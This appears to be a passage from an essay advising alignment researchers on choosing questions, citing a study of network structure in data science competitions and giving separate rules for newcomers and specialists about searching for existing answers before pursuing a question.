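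Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found something similar with real people. In 16 data science competitions, they varied how efficiently information could travel within each group. The groups with less efficient communication consistently found better solutions. The participants were looking for improvements on a difficult problem and adopted only better solutions, so the result may not apply to a question that is already settled. Keeping a settled answer from a researcher doesn't make her search more creative in a way that helps the field.

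Curiosity can reduce crowding, because people with different backgrounds find different things puzzling. The field would lose that variety if everyone followed a single ranking of questions. But newcomers to alignment tend to start with the same few ideas, and people grow more curious about questions that seem popular. A mathematician or economist with unusual questions probably adds more variety than another machine learning graduate with the usual ones. That gives them a better reason to stick with their questions once a search finds no answer.

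The timing of the check also matters. A researcher who writes down her own question and her guess about the answer before she looks at any list of open questions is less likely to end up with the same question as everyone else. She can then use the list to rule out closed questions and see who is working on the rest, without letting its order determine her choice.

### A rule for newcomers and a rule for specialists

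A weaker form of the argument still holds. A researcher should find out what others have done before she spends much time on a question, and let what she learns affect which of her interests she pursues and how. She doesn't need to make herself care about whatever the field lacks, and she shouldn't assume a question is closed just because others in the field say it is.

A newcomer should treat her puzzlement mainly as a reason to read and ask. She should search for an answer and consult someone who knows the area before she spends more than about a week on a question, unless she is working on it for practice. If there is an answer, she should study it until she can reproduce the reasoning or name the step that seems to fail, and in the second case she should ask about that step. If there is no answer, she should ask who else is working on the question and what the answer would change. She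 can then choose the question she is most curious about from those that remain.

A specialist can trust her puzzlement more than a newcomer can, but only in the area she knows well. There, a short search using other fields' vocabulary and a message to someone in a neighbouring field will usually be enough. She also needs problem lists less, and is one of the few people who can work on questions the lists omit, including doubts about accepted results. When she moves into another area, she should follow the newcomer's rule, however experienced she feels.

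She can also make checking work better for other people by telling them what she is working on, publishing failed attempts, and pointing newcomers to the written argument when she tells them a question is closed.
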